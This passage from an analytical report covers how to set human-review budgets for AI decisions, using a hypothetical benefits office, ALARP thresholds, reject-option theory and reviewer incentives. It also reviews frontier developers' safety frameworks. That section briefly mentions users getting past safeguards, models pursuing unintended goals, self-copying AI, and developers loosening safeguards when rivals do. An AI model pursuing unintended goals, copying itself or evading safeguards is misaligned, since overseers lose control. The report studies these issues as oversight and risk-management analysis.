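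Fairness is another argument for a factor that rises with the risk, because such a factor gives priority to the people in most danger. But as with NICE's severity multipliers, the principle doesn't show how large the factor should be.

British judges and ministers have also begun to question the test. In a later case, *Baker v Quantum*, the court called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health safety risk*. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025) reported that the current interpretation of "reasonably practicable" encourages risk aversion and affects costs and time. Its final report, Fingleton's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, recommended new legislation to change the test to what is proportionate to the risk.

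Burges Salmon's *Unlocking the future* (2025) reported that the prime minister had accepted the review's recommendations in principle and promised to implement them within two years. An organisation that borrows the factor of 10 today is therefore relying on old guidance that may soon change. The proposed wording may reduce excessive spending, but it doesn't set the ratio at which a cost becomes disproportionate, so inspectors would still have to judge.

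### How frontier AI developers set limits

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose systems, publish safety frameworks that describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and none expressed that amount as a combination of probability and severity.

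A few companies define how severe a harm must be. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI sets a threshold of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Neither company says how likely such harm would have to be to count as unacceptable. A complete tolerance states both severity and likelihood, as in Stelling and colleagues' example of a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage.

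Developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise to add safeguards or stop, rather than limiting risk directly. OpenAI has one for AI systems that speed up AI research. A model crosses it if a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and this continues for several months. Most of the frameworks are less specific, using phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining how much uplift is meaningful.

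Ziosi and colleagues argue that capability thresholds mainly capture whether harm is possible, and often neglect outside conditions that affect how likely it is. Suppose two companies release equally capable models that could help with a cyberattack, and users get past the safeguards in 1% of attempts on the first and 10% on the second. If everything else is equal, the second model poses 10 times the risk, yet both are at the same capability threshold. A limit on how often safeguards may fail would distinguish them, but Stelling and colleagues scored no company above 10% for setting measurable limits of this kind.

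Ziosi and colleagues find that developers also often leave out safety margins. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a margin to cover uncertainty about the model, the tests and the safeguards. For example, if a company would accept a risk of 1 in 10,000 and its estimates could be wrong by a factor of 3, it should act when the estimate reaches 1 in 30,000.

Some frameworks let the risk limit depend on what competitors do. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the company might lower its safeguards if a rival developed a dangerous capability without equivalent ones, on the grounds that it would then be adding little to the overall risk. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have comparable provisions. This reasoning may be sound for one company at one moment, but the total risk can grow over successive releases. If each of five releases raises the existing risk by 10%, the risk ends up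 61% higher, although no single increase looks large.

A limit also has little force if a company can cross it and carry on. Most of the frameworks contain no clear, binding commitment to halt development when safeguards fall short. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which committed the company to pausing in some circumstances. In February 2026 Anthropic published version 3, which removed its commitments to pause unilaterally, and explained why.

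The scores measure what companies publish, so a company with careful internal practices but a short document scores badly. Several criteria also require judgment, and the assessors' organisation, SaferAI, helped one of the 12 companies, G42, write its framework. These limits cast little doubt on the finding that the probabilities are missing, because anyone can check it by reading the frameworks.

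### Why developers don't state numbers

Some developers say the science is too immature to set limits on some risks. Google DeepMind sets no explicit acceptance criteria for the risk that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, because it regards its thresholds for that risk as exploratory. Cohere excludes several risks, including AI systems that copy themselves, because it considers the methods for studying their likelihood immature. Meta hopes that publishing its approach will encourage research on how to quantify risks and benefits.

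Another reason is competition. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its rivals went ahead with weaker safeguards. Stelling and colleagues add that detailed commitments may expose a company to legal liability. California can fine developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks, which is harder to do when the commitments are vague.

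The scientific uncertainty helps explain why developers don't estimate the risk, but it explains less well why they don't say how much risk they would accept. A company can decide that it will not accept more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe each year before it knows how to measure that chance. Engineers can estimate the risk at HSE's chemical plant without watching it for 100,000 years, because they have failure records for valves and tanks. AI developers have no comparable record of AI-assisted catastrophes, so outsiders would struggle to check whether a developer was meeting its limit, although they could see if it later relaxed the limit.

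The worry that a firm with a strict limit on risk will lose business to less strict rivals is a better argument for a common limit than for having none. Aircraft manufacturers don't lose business to rivals with a looser standard for catastrophic failure, because the regulator sets one standard for all of them.

### Safety cases and the risk that remains

A developer can also use a safety case to justify releasing a system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The UK nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise AI developers and researchers for building safety cases mainly around tests at the time of release. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when they begin the design and keep revising it until the system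 is retired.

Some risk always remains after an organisation has done what it can. In a traditional safety case, a named "risk owner" has to accept that residual risk or spend more to reduce it. For an oversight budget, the case would include evidence for how many severe errors the chosen design prevents and reasons for rejecting a more protective one.

Feakins and colleagues raise the problem that if human extinction is infinitely severe, even a negligible probability of it seems to make the risk infinite. They respond with the ALARP principle, under which the risk owner may release the system if reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate.

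The principle alone doesn't solve the problem. If the company assigns the harm an infinite value, any reduction in its probability also has infinite value, and C ÷ B is zero for any measure with a finite cost. The company could then never refuse a measure that reduced the risk, however slightly. If it uses a finite value, the answer depends on that value and on a probability that nobody knows and that needs separate methods to estimate. British regulators also apply the principle only to risks already below the unacceptable level, and a developer that hasn't said where that level is cannot show that its system is below it.

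For now, AI developers themselves decide whether to accept the residual risk. OpenAI's framework gives this decision to the company's leadership, although the board can reverse it. Stelling and colleagues found that almost none of the 12 companies described seeking outside guidance or public input on how much risk to accept, even though the harm from a catastrophe would fall mostly on people outside the company.

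## Choosing which AI outputs to review and how large the budget should be

The benefits office has set its spending threshold, but it can't tell in advance which decisions contain a severe error. It can estimate how likely each decision is to contain one, then use that estimate, the threshold and the cost of a review to work out which decisions a person should read. The review budget is the total cost of those reviews.

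### The review cut-off

Reviewing one output costs c. The output contains a severe error with probability p, and reviewers correct a share d of the severe errors they read, in time to prevent the harm. One review therefore prevents a severe error with probability p × d. If preventing a severe error is worth λ, the spending threshold, the organisation should buy the review when

p × d × λ > c

Dividing both sides by d × λ gives the review cut-off, the probability of severe error above which an output goes to a reviewer:

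p > c ÷ (d × λ)

At the benefits office, a review costs $10, reviewers correct 80% of the severe errors they read, and λ is $30,000. The cut-off is $10 ÷ (0.8 × $30,000), or 1 in 2,400.

After the automated checker has run, the riskiest 5% of decisions (50,000) contain 200 severe errors, or 1 in 250. Reviewing an average decision in this group is worth $96, nearly ten times the cost of the review. The other 950,000 decisions contain 100 severe errors, or 1 in 9,500, and reviewing an average decision among them is worth about $2.50.

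The cut-off is as low as 1 in 2,400 because preventing one severe error is worth 3,000 times the cost of a review. It may look too low in practice, since a reviewer working close to the cut-off would find almost nothing wrong all week.

The rule comes from work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, considered when a machine should reject a character blurred by worn print or electrical noise instead of guessing. Chow weighted the possible outcomes and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the modern form of Chow's rule, in which an error has a loss of 1 and the machine rejects a character if its best guess has a probability of at most 1 minus the loss from rejecting. If the loss from rejecting is a tenth of the loss from an error, the machine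 should reject any character that it has at least a 10% chance of misreading.

Under Chow's rule, each rejection has a fixed cost and leads to no further loss. At the benefits office, this would mean that reviewers correct every error they read, and the cut-off would be 1 in 3,000. The office's cut-off is higher, at 1 in 2,400, because its reviewers miss a fifth of the errors they read.

### Adding up the reviews that pass

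The average for a large group can hide decisions on the other side of the cut-off. Some of the riskiest 5% might not be worth reviewing, and some of the rest might be. Suppose the office divides its ranking more finely and finds this:

| Decisions, riskiest first | Number | Severe errors | Chance of one | Errors corrected | Cost per error corrected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First 1% | 10,000 | 120 | 1 in 83 | 96 | $1,040 |
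| Next 1% | 10,000 | 40 | 1 in 250 | 32 | $3,125 |
| Next 3% | 30,000 | 40 | 1 in 750 | 32 | $9,375 |
| Next 5% | 50,000 | 20 | 1 in 2,500 | 16 | $31,250 |
| Last 90% | 900,000 | 80 | 1 in 11,250 | 64 | $140,625 |

The first three groups pass and the fourth narrowly fails. The office should therefore review 50,000 decisions, at a cost of $500,000.

The right budget depends on how often the AI system makes severe errors. If a faulty update doubled the severe errors in every group, the fourth group's rate would rise to 1 in 1,250, high enough to justify review, and the right budget would double to $1 million. An office that sets its review budget as a fixed share of payroll, or as a fixed percentage of decisions, would not adjust for this change.

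The table also leaves out the errors that reviewers introduce. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026), a theoretical paper about software that reads invoices and bank statements, includes them by comparing the chance of error before and after review. Review is worthwhile only if it lowers that chance by more than c ÷ λ. The office's reviewers introduce 10 severe errors in 50,000 reviews. At $30,000 per error, this adds $6 to the cost of each review. The cut-off rises from 1 in 2,400 to 1 in 1,500, but the same three groups still pass.

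A harder problem is that the rule needs accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong. It proposes a separate threshold for each class of data, and reports better results on remote-sensing images. Similarly, if the office's software understated the risk by a factor of 3 for claimants with handwritten medical records, the office could send their cases to review once the estimated risk reaches 1 in 7,200.

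It would first have to discover the mistake, and even 10,000 audits of decisions at the cut-off would find only about 4 severe errors.

### The price that a fixed budget implies

Many organisations instead set the budget first. If the benefits office had only $200,000 for human review, it could read 20,000 decisions and would do best to read the riskiest. The last errors it corrected would cost $3,125 each to correct. It would not review the next riskiest group, where correcting an error costs $9,375. That budget implies a limit on spending per corrected error somewhere between $3,125 and $9,375.

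Economists call the implied figure a shadow price. For a review budget, it is the cost per prevented error of the last review bought. (With a smooth ranking instead of five groups, the last review bought and the first one refused would cost almost the same per error, so the budget would imply a single price.)

The average cost can differ greatly from the shadow price. A review budget of $1 million would correct 176 severe errors at an average of about $5,700 each, well below the limit of an office willing to pay $30,000. But the second $500,000 would correct only 16 of them, at $31,250 each, which is above that limit.

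Shadow prices also show where to move money. If the last review at one office costs $3,000 per prevented error and the last review at another costs $20,000, moving some of the budget from the second office to the first prevents more errors for the same total spending.

Managers who dislike putting a price on a severe error may hope to avoid it by fixing the number of reviews. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, show why this changes less than it seems to. They compare three ways of setting the problem:

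- put a price on each rejection
- cap the average loss on the outputs that the system accepts
- fix the share of outputs that the system must accept

They prove that, if the probabilities are known, all three lead to the same kind of strategy, which ranks outputs by expected loss and cuts the ranking at one point. If many outputs tie at that point, the strategy may have to choose among them at random. A manager who fixes the number of reviews therefore gets the same list that some price would have produced. Chow's 1957 paper already covered both the version with a price and the version with a fixed number of reviews, the latter as the problem of minimizing the error rate at a given rejection rate.

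An organisation that sets a budget and a risk limit may find that no cut-off satisfies both. Suppose a regulator allowed the benefits office no more than 150 severe errors a year after all checks. The office would barely meet this limit with 50,000 reviews, but 20,000 reviews would leave about 176 severe errors. Lonkar says such a system does not qualify to run without full review, and its owner must not relax the cut-off after seeing the test results.

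### Why savings shrink as the budget grows

In the benefits-office table, each group of reviews costs more per error corrected than the one before. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) proves that this pattern holds whenever an organisation reviews its cases in the right order.

The saving from reviewing a case is the expected cost of accepting the AI system's answer minus the expected cost of sending it to a reviewer. An organisation that can afford k reviews should review the k cases with the largest savings, starting with the largest. Each review then saves no more than the one before, and the organisation should stop when the saving reaches zero, even if it has money left.

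A budget should therefore be a ceiling. If a manager orders staff to review exactly 10% of decisions every month, some of those reviews may cost more than they save.

The proof assumes that reviewing one case doesn't change the saving from reviewing another. Tired reviewers and long queues both break that assumption.

### Reviewing predictions about the Columbia River

Yu and colleagues tried several review policies on a model that uses weather and river-flow data to predict whether the Columbia River, in the north-western United States, is warmer than 18°C. Water above that temperature can harm salmon. They trained the model on years before 2011 and tested it on 1,208 days from the migration seasons of 2015 onwards. It was right 92.7% of the time.

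They set the cost of a missed warm day at 100, a false alarm at 3 and a review at 1. At those costs, and with a perfect reviewer, a prediction that the water is cool enough goes to review if its chance of being wrong is above 1 in 100, and a prediction that it is too warm goes to review if that chance is above 1 in 3.

| Policy | Days reviewed | Cost per day |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model alone, original setting | 0% | about 2.6 |
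| Hand-built review rule | 74.8% | 1.244 |
| Review every day | 100% | 1.000 |
| Model alone, adjusted for the costs | 0% | 0.596 |
| Review by a learned estimate of risk | 44.0% | 0.567 |
| Review by Chow's rule | 31.0% | 0.416 |

(The 2.6 follows from their finding that the learned estimate cost 78.4% less than the unadjusted model.)

The hand-built rule sent 93.2% of the model's errors to review, the highest share of any policy. Yet it cost twice as much as the adjusted model without review, and more than reviewing every day. Its reviews cost 0.748 a day, leaving about 0.5 a day for errors that got through, which over the whole test equals the cost of six missed warm days. The rule let through about six of the model's roughly 88 errors, so nearly all of those six must have been missed warm days.

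The adjusted model used a lower probability threshold for predicting a warm day, which replaced costly misses with less costly false alarms. This saved about 2 units a day without any review. An organisation should look for such a change before it hires reviewers. The benefits office, for instance, could have its AI system leave a payment running whenever the evidence for stopping it is weak.

Chow's rule did best, even though the learned estimate was slightly better at ranking predictions by their chance of being wrong. The learned estimate had to identify risks near 1 in 100 after training on only 1,195 examples. The benefits office's cut-off is 24 times lower, so a learned estimate would need far more data there. Across 12 other prediction models, however, the learned estimate cost less than Chow's rule on six.

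Yu and colleagues then applied the policies at ten other river stations without retraining the model, whose error rate there ranged from 33.6% to 82.8%. Chow's rule relies on the model's confidence. The model was badly overconfident at these stations, so the rule sent at most 35.6% of days for review and was never the cheapest policy. Reviewing every day was cheapest at eight of the ten stations. An office that extends its AI system to a new type of claim is in a similar position, and should probably review all of those claims until audits show that the estimated risks are reliable.

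The study used illustrative costs and a simulated reviewer who was always right. The task was easy, since a model given only the month was right 94.1% of the time.

### How accurate reviewers need to be

When Yu and colleagues stopped assuming a perfect reviewer, they found that review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the AI system on the reviewed cases. On the days that the learned estimate selected for review, the system was right 93.05% of the time. A simulated reviewer who was right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while one who was right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%.

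Cost has a different break-even point, because a mediocre reviewer may still catch expensive errors. When the reviewer was right only 70% of the time and the policy allowed for this, the cost was 1.563 a day, well below the original model's 2.6. However, the adjusted model did much better with no reviewer.

The accuracy test is far stricter when errors are rare. Of the riskiest 5% of decisions at the benefits office, 99.6% contain no severe error. Reviewers who got a random 1% of these decisions wrong would correct 198 of the 200 severe errors but spoil 498 sound decisions. If each spoiled decision wrongly stopped a disability payment, the office would end up with 300 more severe errors than with no review.

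The office's actual reviewers miss 40 of the 200 errors, but they do much more good because they introduce only 10 new ones. The office should test its reviewers on sound decisions as well as seeded errors, because a reviewer who overturns everything suspicious would score perfectly on seeded errors alone.

Yu and colleagues simulated reviewers who made mistakes at random. Real reviewers probably make more mistakes on hard cases, which are the cases a good cut-off selects for review.

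### Errors that reviewers cannot repair

The benefits office assumes that reviewers correct 80% of severe errors of every kind. If some kinds are much harder to correct, d varies between outputs, and the riskiest outputs may not be the best ones to review.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested this on 720 answers built from public datasets of financial reports and scientific claims. Half the answers contained deliberate errors, and the budget covered 144 reviews. One queue ranked answers by their estimated risk of being wrong. The other used

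risk × repairability × impact ÷ cost of review

which is p × d × λ ÷ c with a different d and λ for each type of error.

Almost all the reviews in both queues went to wrong answers. Each queue left about 60% of the wrong answers unreviewed, the lowest share possible with 144 reviews and 360 errors. But the queue ranked by risk led to about 43 repairs, and the other queue to about 102. Wrong figures were easy to repair because the right ones were in the source table, but claims that went further than their evidence were much harder to repair because the evidence didn't point to a single correct version.

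The second queue achieved this partly by favouring minor errors. It reviewed none of the overstated claims in the main run, and the errors it left unreviewed accounted for 66.8% of the total impact, compared with 54.9% for the queue ranked by risk. An organisation that judged its reviewers by the number of repairs would also encourage them to favour minor errors.

No human reviewer took part. Park and colleagues set the repairability and impact scores by hand and used fixed rules to determine which errors counted as repaired. When they raised the inputs to the repairability scores by 0.2, the second queue lost its advantage. The rules also gave no credit for withholding a wrong answer that nobody could fix, although doing so may prevent the harm just as well in practice.

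At the benefits office, some wrongful stops contradict a document in the file, while others happen because a doctor's letter never arrived. If reviewers could correct only 10% of the stops caused by a missing letter, the cut-off for reviewing cases at risk of this error would be 1 in 300 instead of 1 in 2,400. The office might do better to let reviewers keep the payment running while someone asks for the letter, which would raise d and lower the cut-off.

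### Reviewers who tire

A reviewer who reads too many cases may start approving them without much thought. Each extra review then makes the reviewer worse at the others.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this for an AI agent that writes and runs code. Turan collected 125 possible actions, such as deleting files or deploying software, and judged that 83 needed a person to approve or block them. Simple rules and an AI model scored each action for risk, and actions that scored above a cut-off went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer made no mistakes up to a set number of reviews. After that, the reviewer's reliability fell by 2 percentage points with each review until it reached 20%.

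| Reviews before fatigue begins | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything goes to review |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, sending everything to the reviewer let more dangerous actions through than sending about two-thirds. Turan says this follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which was not fitted to data from real people. The high percentages also reflect a deliberately difficult set of actions. An organisation therefore can't use the simulation to work out how much review is too much, but it shows that the limit can be well short of reviewing everything.

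The benefits office can work out how much reviewer fatigue it could tolerate. Its reviewers correct 160 of the 200 severe errors in the riskiest 5% of decisions. If they also reviewed the next 5%, they would see another 20 severe errors. But if the heavier load cut the share they correct from 80% to 72%, they would correct 158 of the 220. The office would have spent another $500,000 and corrected two fewer errors.

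The office could avoid much of this by hiring more reviewers instead of giving each one more cases. Turan's simulation has only one reviewer, so it doesn't test the effect of hiring more. More staff wouldn't prevent boredom, though, because each reviewer would still read 2,500 decisions in the added group for every severe error. The office can check for fatigue by comparing how many seeded errors its reviewers catch early and late in a shift.

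### Reviews that delay other work

A reviewer can handle only one case at a time, so reviewing one keeps the others waiting. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team that reviews AI drafts as they arrive and redoes the work when an error slips through. In this model, the average wait grows in proportion to ρ ÷ (1 − ρ), other things being equal, where ρ is the share of the team's capacity in use. That factor rises from 1 at 50% of capacity to 9 at 90%. The same review can therefore delay other cases much more when the team is busy.

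Their review cut-off is

θ ÷ (κ × K)

Here θ is the cost of the delay that an hour of review imposes on other work, κ measures how quickly checking removes risk, and K is the loss from an error that escapes. The formula has the same form as c ÷ (d × λ), but θ depends on how much reviewing the team does. More review lengthens the queue, which raises θ, and a higher θ discourages review. Bartolucci and Vivo solve for the point where these effects balance.

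In their example, the cut-off is 10.6% when most drafts carry a middling risk and rises to 32.9% when high-risk drafts become more common. Reviewers then also spend less time on each draft they check. Under the formula, a draft with a 50% chance of containing an error gets about 13 minutes of checking, down from about 46.

These illustrative numbers come from a mathematical model of a single team, with no data from a real workplace. Bartolucci and Vivo describe the reviewers' behaviour as rational, which is true as long as the team can't grow. For the manager who sets the budget, a high cost of delay is a reason to add reviewers.

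Suppose that in a busy month each extra review at the benefits office delays other claims by a combined 30 days, and the office values a day's wait at $1. A review then costs $40, including $30 for the delay, and the cut-off rises to 1 in 600. The 30,000 decisions a year with a 1-in-750 chance of severe error would fall below the cut-off while the backlog lasted. But reviewing one of them is still worth $32, so the office should hire temporary staff to review them if it can do so for less than $32 per review without adding to the queue.

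## Comparing oversight designs

The benefits office uses the review cut-off to determine which decisions a person should read. It also has to choose between whole oversight designs, and it can't do that using cost per prevented severe error alone.

### Three rules that disagree

| Design | Yearly cost | Severe errors prevented | Average cost | Incremental cost | Net benefit at $30,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
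| A: checker only | $0.2m | 200 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $5.8m |
| B: checker, plus review of the riskiest 5% | $0.7m | 350 | $2,000 | $3,333 | $9.8m |
| C: checker, plus review of everything | $10.2m | 400 | $25,500 | $190,000 | $1.8m |

A design's average cost per prevented severe error is its total cost divided by the number of severe errors it prevents. Its incremental cost is the extra cost divided by the extra severe errors prevented, compared with the next cheaper design (or, for A, with no oversight).

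Design B has the highest net benefit. A manager who looks for the lowest cost per prevented error will choose A instead, while one who accepts any design with an average cost below the $30,000 threshold will accept all three and may then pick C because it prevents the most errors.

Design A has the lowest average cost per prevented severe error because it prevents only the errors that are cheapest to prevent. Adding human review of the riskiest 5% would prevent another 150 severe errors for $500,000. If preventing each one is worth $30,000, the added benefit is $4.5 million, so an office that stops at Design A gives up $4 million of net benefit.

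C's average cost per prevented error is below the threshold only because it includes the 350 errors that B already prevents for $0.7 million. Preventing the other 50 costs $9.5 million and is worth $1.5 million, so moving from B to C loses $8 million.

The review method that takes the least time per item found can still miss more than half the items. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* (Baser, 2026) cites a conference abstract that compared three ways of reviewing evidence from 234 publications. People working alone found 88.7% of the relevant items. People working with AI found 80.6% in about half the time, and AI alone found 48.4% in about a fifth of the time. If the unaided work took 100 hours and there were 100 items to find, AI alone would need 0.4 hours per item found, people with AI 0.6 and people alone 1.1. Moving from AI alone to people with AI would take about 0.9 hours for each extra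 item found, and moving from people with AI to people alone would take about 6.3.

### Why incremental cost and net benefit agree

The office can buy only one of A, B and C, so it needs to know what it gains by choosing one over another. For A and B, the difference in net benefit is

(N_B − N_A) × λ − (C_B − C_A)

N is the number of severe errors each design prevents, C is its cost and λ is the spending threshold. The difference is above zero exactly when

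(C_B − C_A) ÷ (N_B − N_A) < λ

The left side is B's incremental cost. An office will therefore get the highest net benefit if it first removes any designs that are never worth buying, then keeps moving to the next design until the incremental cost passes its threshold.

One such design would be the checker plus human review of a random 5% of decisions. It would cost $0.7 million, like B, but prevent only 210 severe errors. B dominates it, meaning B is at least as good on both cost and errors prevented, and better on one of them. The random design's average cost is only $3,333 per prevented severe error, so a manager who looked only at that figure would approve it.

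The incremental costs also show that the office doesn't need a precise threshold to choose B, which has the highest net benefit at any threshold between $3,333 and $190,000. When the office varied its estimate of how often a severe error leads to a death, the threshold ranged from $17,220 to $157,800, so B still had the highest net benefit.

Leaving a design off the list can change which one an office buys, so a company that sells full human review has a reason not to mention B. Without B, C is compared with A, and C's incremental cost is $50,000. An office with a $60,000 threshold would then buy C, although B would give it almost the same protection for $9.5 million less.

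### When the lowest ratio is the right choice

When several measures share a fixed budget, buying those with the lowest cost per prevented severe error first prevents the most errors, provided the organisation can buy part of a measure and buying one doesn't change the cost or effect of another. The individual reviews within B nearly meet these conditions, since reading one decision doesn't stop the office from reading another.

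If the office can't buy part of a measure, the ranking can fail. Suppose it has $100,000 to spend on either or both of these:

- a new data check that costs $60,000 and prevents 30 severe errors, at $2,000 each
- a training course that costs $100,000 and prevents 40, at $2,500 each

The data check ranks first by cost per prevented error. Paying for it leaves $40,000, which isn't enough for the course, so the office prevents 30 errors when it could have prevented 40 by choosing the course. If the office could train 40% of the staff for $40,000 and prevent 16 more errors, the ranking would be right, and the total would be 46.

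### Changing the assumptions about C

The gross-disproportion test could make C compulsory, but only if the disproportion factor is at least about 6.3. With a factor of 3, the office must pay up to $90,000 per severe error prevented, and C costs more than that. With a factor of 10, the limit rises to $300,000 and the office must adopt C.

That calculation applies the factor to incremental cost. If an inspector instead compared C to having no oversight, C would pass with a factor of 1, because it costs $10.2 million and the 400 errors it prevents are worth $12 million.

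C also depends on reviewers staying alert. If fatigue cut the share of severe errors they correct from 80% to 60%, they would correct 180 of the 300 left by the checker and introduce 40 new ones. C would then prevent 340 errors in all, 10 fewer than B, for $9.5 million more. B would dominate C, so no threshold or disproportion factor could justify buying C.

Even if reviewers corrected every error and introduced none, each severe error C prevented beyond B's 350 would cost about $63,000, which is still above a $30,000 threshold. With current reviewers, C would meet that threshold only if its extra reviews cost less than $1.58 each, compared with $10 now.

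### Making the figures comparable

Suppose a supplier offers a rival checker at $800 per severe error prevented, which looks better than A's $1,000. If half the errors the supplier counted are payments that arrived a month late, which the office doesn't class as severe, the rival checker costs $1,600 per severe error prevented under the office's definition.

The cost per prevented error also depends on the mix of errors. A supplier's trial might use only wrongful stops that contradict a document in the file, and reviewers correct 80% of these. If half of the office's errors came instead from missing doctor's letters, where reviewers correct only 10%, they would correct 45% overall. B's human review would then prevent a net 80 severe errors instead of 150, at an incremental cost of $6,250 per severe error prevented.

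Comparing designs also requires a common baseline. An office can't compare one supplier's reduction from 500 severe errors with another's reduction from 300 unless it knows why the starting points differ.

Lonkar proposes a list of figures that would help outsiders compare review systems. It includes the share of outputs reviewed, the time per review, the share of reviews that lead to a correction, the share of the machine's errors that reviewers accept, and the share of correct outputs that they make wrong. It also includes how often reviewers agree with each other and how many cases they leave unresolved. If a supplier reports only the share of outputs reviewed, buyers cannot estimate how many errors the reviewers prevent.

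### Layers that catch the same errors

Most designs have several layers, and adding up the errors each layer would prevent alone can count the same error twice. Suppose a second checker costs another $200,000 and, working alone, would also prevent 200 of the office's 500 severe errors. The two suppliers' figures add up to 400. If the checkers missed errors independently, the second would catch 40% of the 300 that the first missed, and the pair would prevent 320. If the first checker also caught 180 of the second's 200, the pair would prevent only 220.

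In that last case, the pair is a poor purchase, even though its average cost of $1,818 is lower than B's and it prevents its 20 extra errors for $10,000 each, well below the threshold. For the same $400,000, the office could use B for a random 40% of its decisions and A for the rest, and prevent 260 errors instead of 220. Economists call it extended dominance when a mix of two other designs beats a third. It shows up as an incremental cost that falls as the designs get more expensive, here from $10,000 between A and the pair to about $2,300 between the pair and B.

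Two checkers are likely to overlap heavily when they read the same information. In Wang and colleagues' study of failed AI-agent runs, 72% contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. They conclude that independent judges reading the unused evidence are among the controls that could address most of the failures. Nobody reran the tasks with such judges, but the finding suggests that a second checker will add more if it reads something the first one ignored, such as the original doctor's letter.

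The total cost of several oversight layers isn't always the sum of their separate costs, because cutting one layer can create more work in another. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) examines fraud review in which audits supply the evidence needed to let software decide cases alone. On one set of transactions, with 5% of automated cases audited, people reviewed 27.0% of all cases, including the audits. Raising the audit rate to 10% cut the total to 23.2%, but raising it to 30% increased the total to 37.6%. On two other datasets, low audit rates produced too little evidence to permit automation, so people reviewed nearly every case.

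### Why better AI makes oversight look worse

A better AI system makes fewer errors, but reviewers still have to read the same number of decisions. Suppose the benefits office gets a new model that makes fewer errors, and the errors caught by the checker and those in the riskiest 5% fall in proportion. The costs stay the same, and reviewers still introduce 10 severe errors under B and 40 under C.

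| Severe errors without oversight | A prevents | B prevents | C prevents | A's average cost | B's incremental cost |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 | 200 | 350 | 400 | $1,000 | $3,333 |
| 250 | 100 | 170 | 180 | $2,000 | $7,143 |
| 100 | 40 | 62 | 48 | $5,000 | $22,727 |
| 50 | 20 | 26 | 4 | $10,000 | $83,333 |

At a threshold of $30,000, B's human review stops being worth buying once the model makes fewer than about 83 severe errors a year. C does badly well before errors fall that low, and with the best of these models, its reviewers introduce more severe errors than they correct.

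The cost per prevented severe error rises even though claimants are better off. In an office that uses the original model and B, 150 severe errors a year still do harm, compared with 30 in an office that has no human review but whose model makes only 50. A regulator that ranked offices by this ratio would put the second office last.

Money for oversight could also be spent on a better model. If an extra $1 million a year bought a model that makes 100 severe errors instead of 500, claimants would face 400 fewer severe errors before any checking. C prevents the same number for $10.2 million.

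### Paying reviewers to stay alert

The calculation so far assumes that reviewers keep correcting 80% of the errors they see, however rare errors become. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school question this. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, they find that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. An organisation might then rationally delay using better AI, do without human oversight, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps its staff engaged.

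The reason is simple if reviewers earn a fee, R, for each correct decision. A reviewer who approves everything is wrong only when the AI system is wrong, which happens with probability p. Careful checking corrects a share d of those errors, so it raises the reviewer's expected pay by R × p × d. If careful checking takes effort that the reviewer values at e, the fee has to satisfy

R ≥ e ÷ (p × d)

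In the riskiest 5% of the benefits office's decisions, p is 1 in 250 and d is 80%. If careful checking takes $2 worth of extra effort, the fee must be at least $625 per decision, or about $31 million a year. Halving the error rate would double the minimum fee.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that under any scheme that raises pay linearly with accuracy, the cost of sustaining a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the error rate. More elaborate schemes that base pay only on accuracy have the same problem, but the minimum cost that Yin and colleagues prove for them can grow much more slowly, in proportion to log(1/p). When the error rate falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the first minimum rises a hundredfold and the second only doubles.

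Their solution is to plant errors and pay reviewers a bonus for correcting them. If 1% of the office's 50,000 reviews contained a planted error and each correction earned $250, careful checking would again be worth $2 a review to the reviewer. The office would pay for about 400 corrections, or $100,000 a year, however reliable its AI system became. If the $10 cost of a review didn't already cover these bonuses, B's incremental cost would rise from $3,333 to $4,000. The scheme works only if reviewers can't tell planted errors from real ones, so Yin and colleagues suggest altering the AI system's output slightly or reusing past mistakes that staff corrected.

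The model assumes that reviewers do only the work that benefits them financially and that they know how often the AI system is wrong. In practice, caseworkers usually earn a salary, many care about claimants, and a supervisor can notice someone who approves a file every ten seconds. So the $31 million isn't a forecast, but the mechanism is still a good reason for the office to measure d again whenever its AI system improves.

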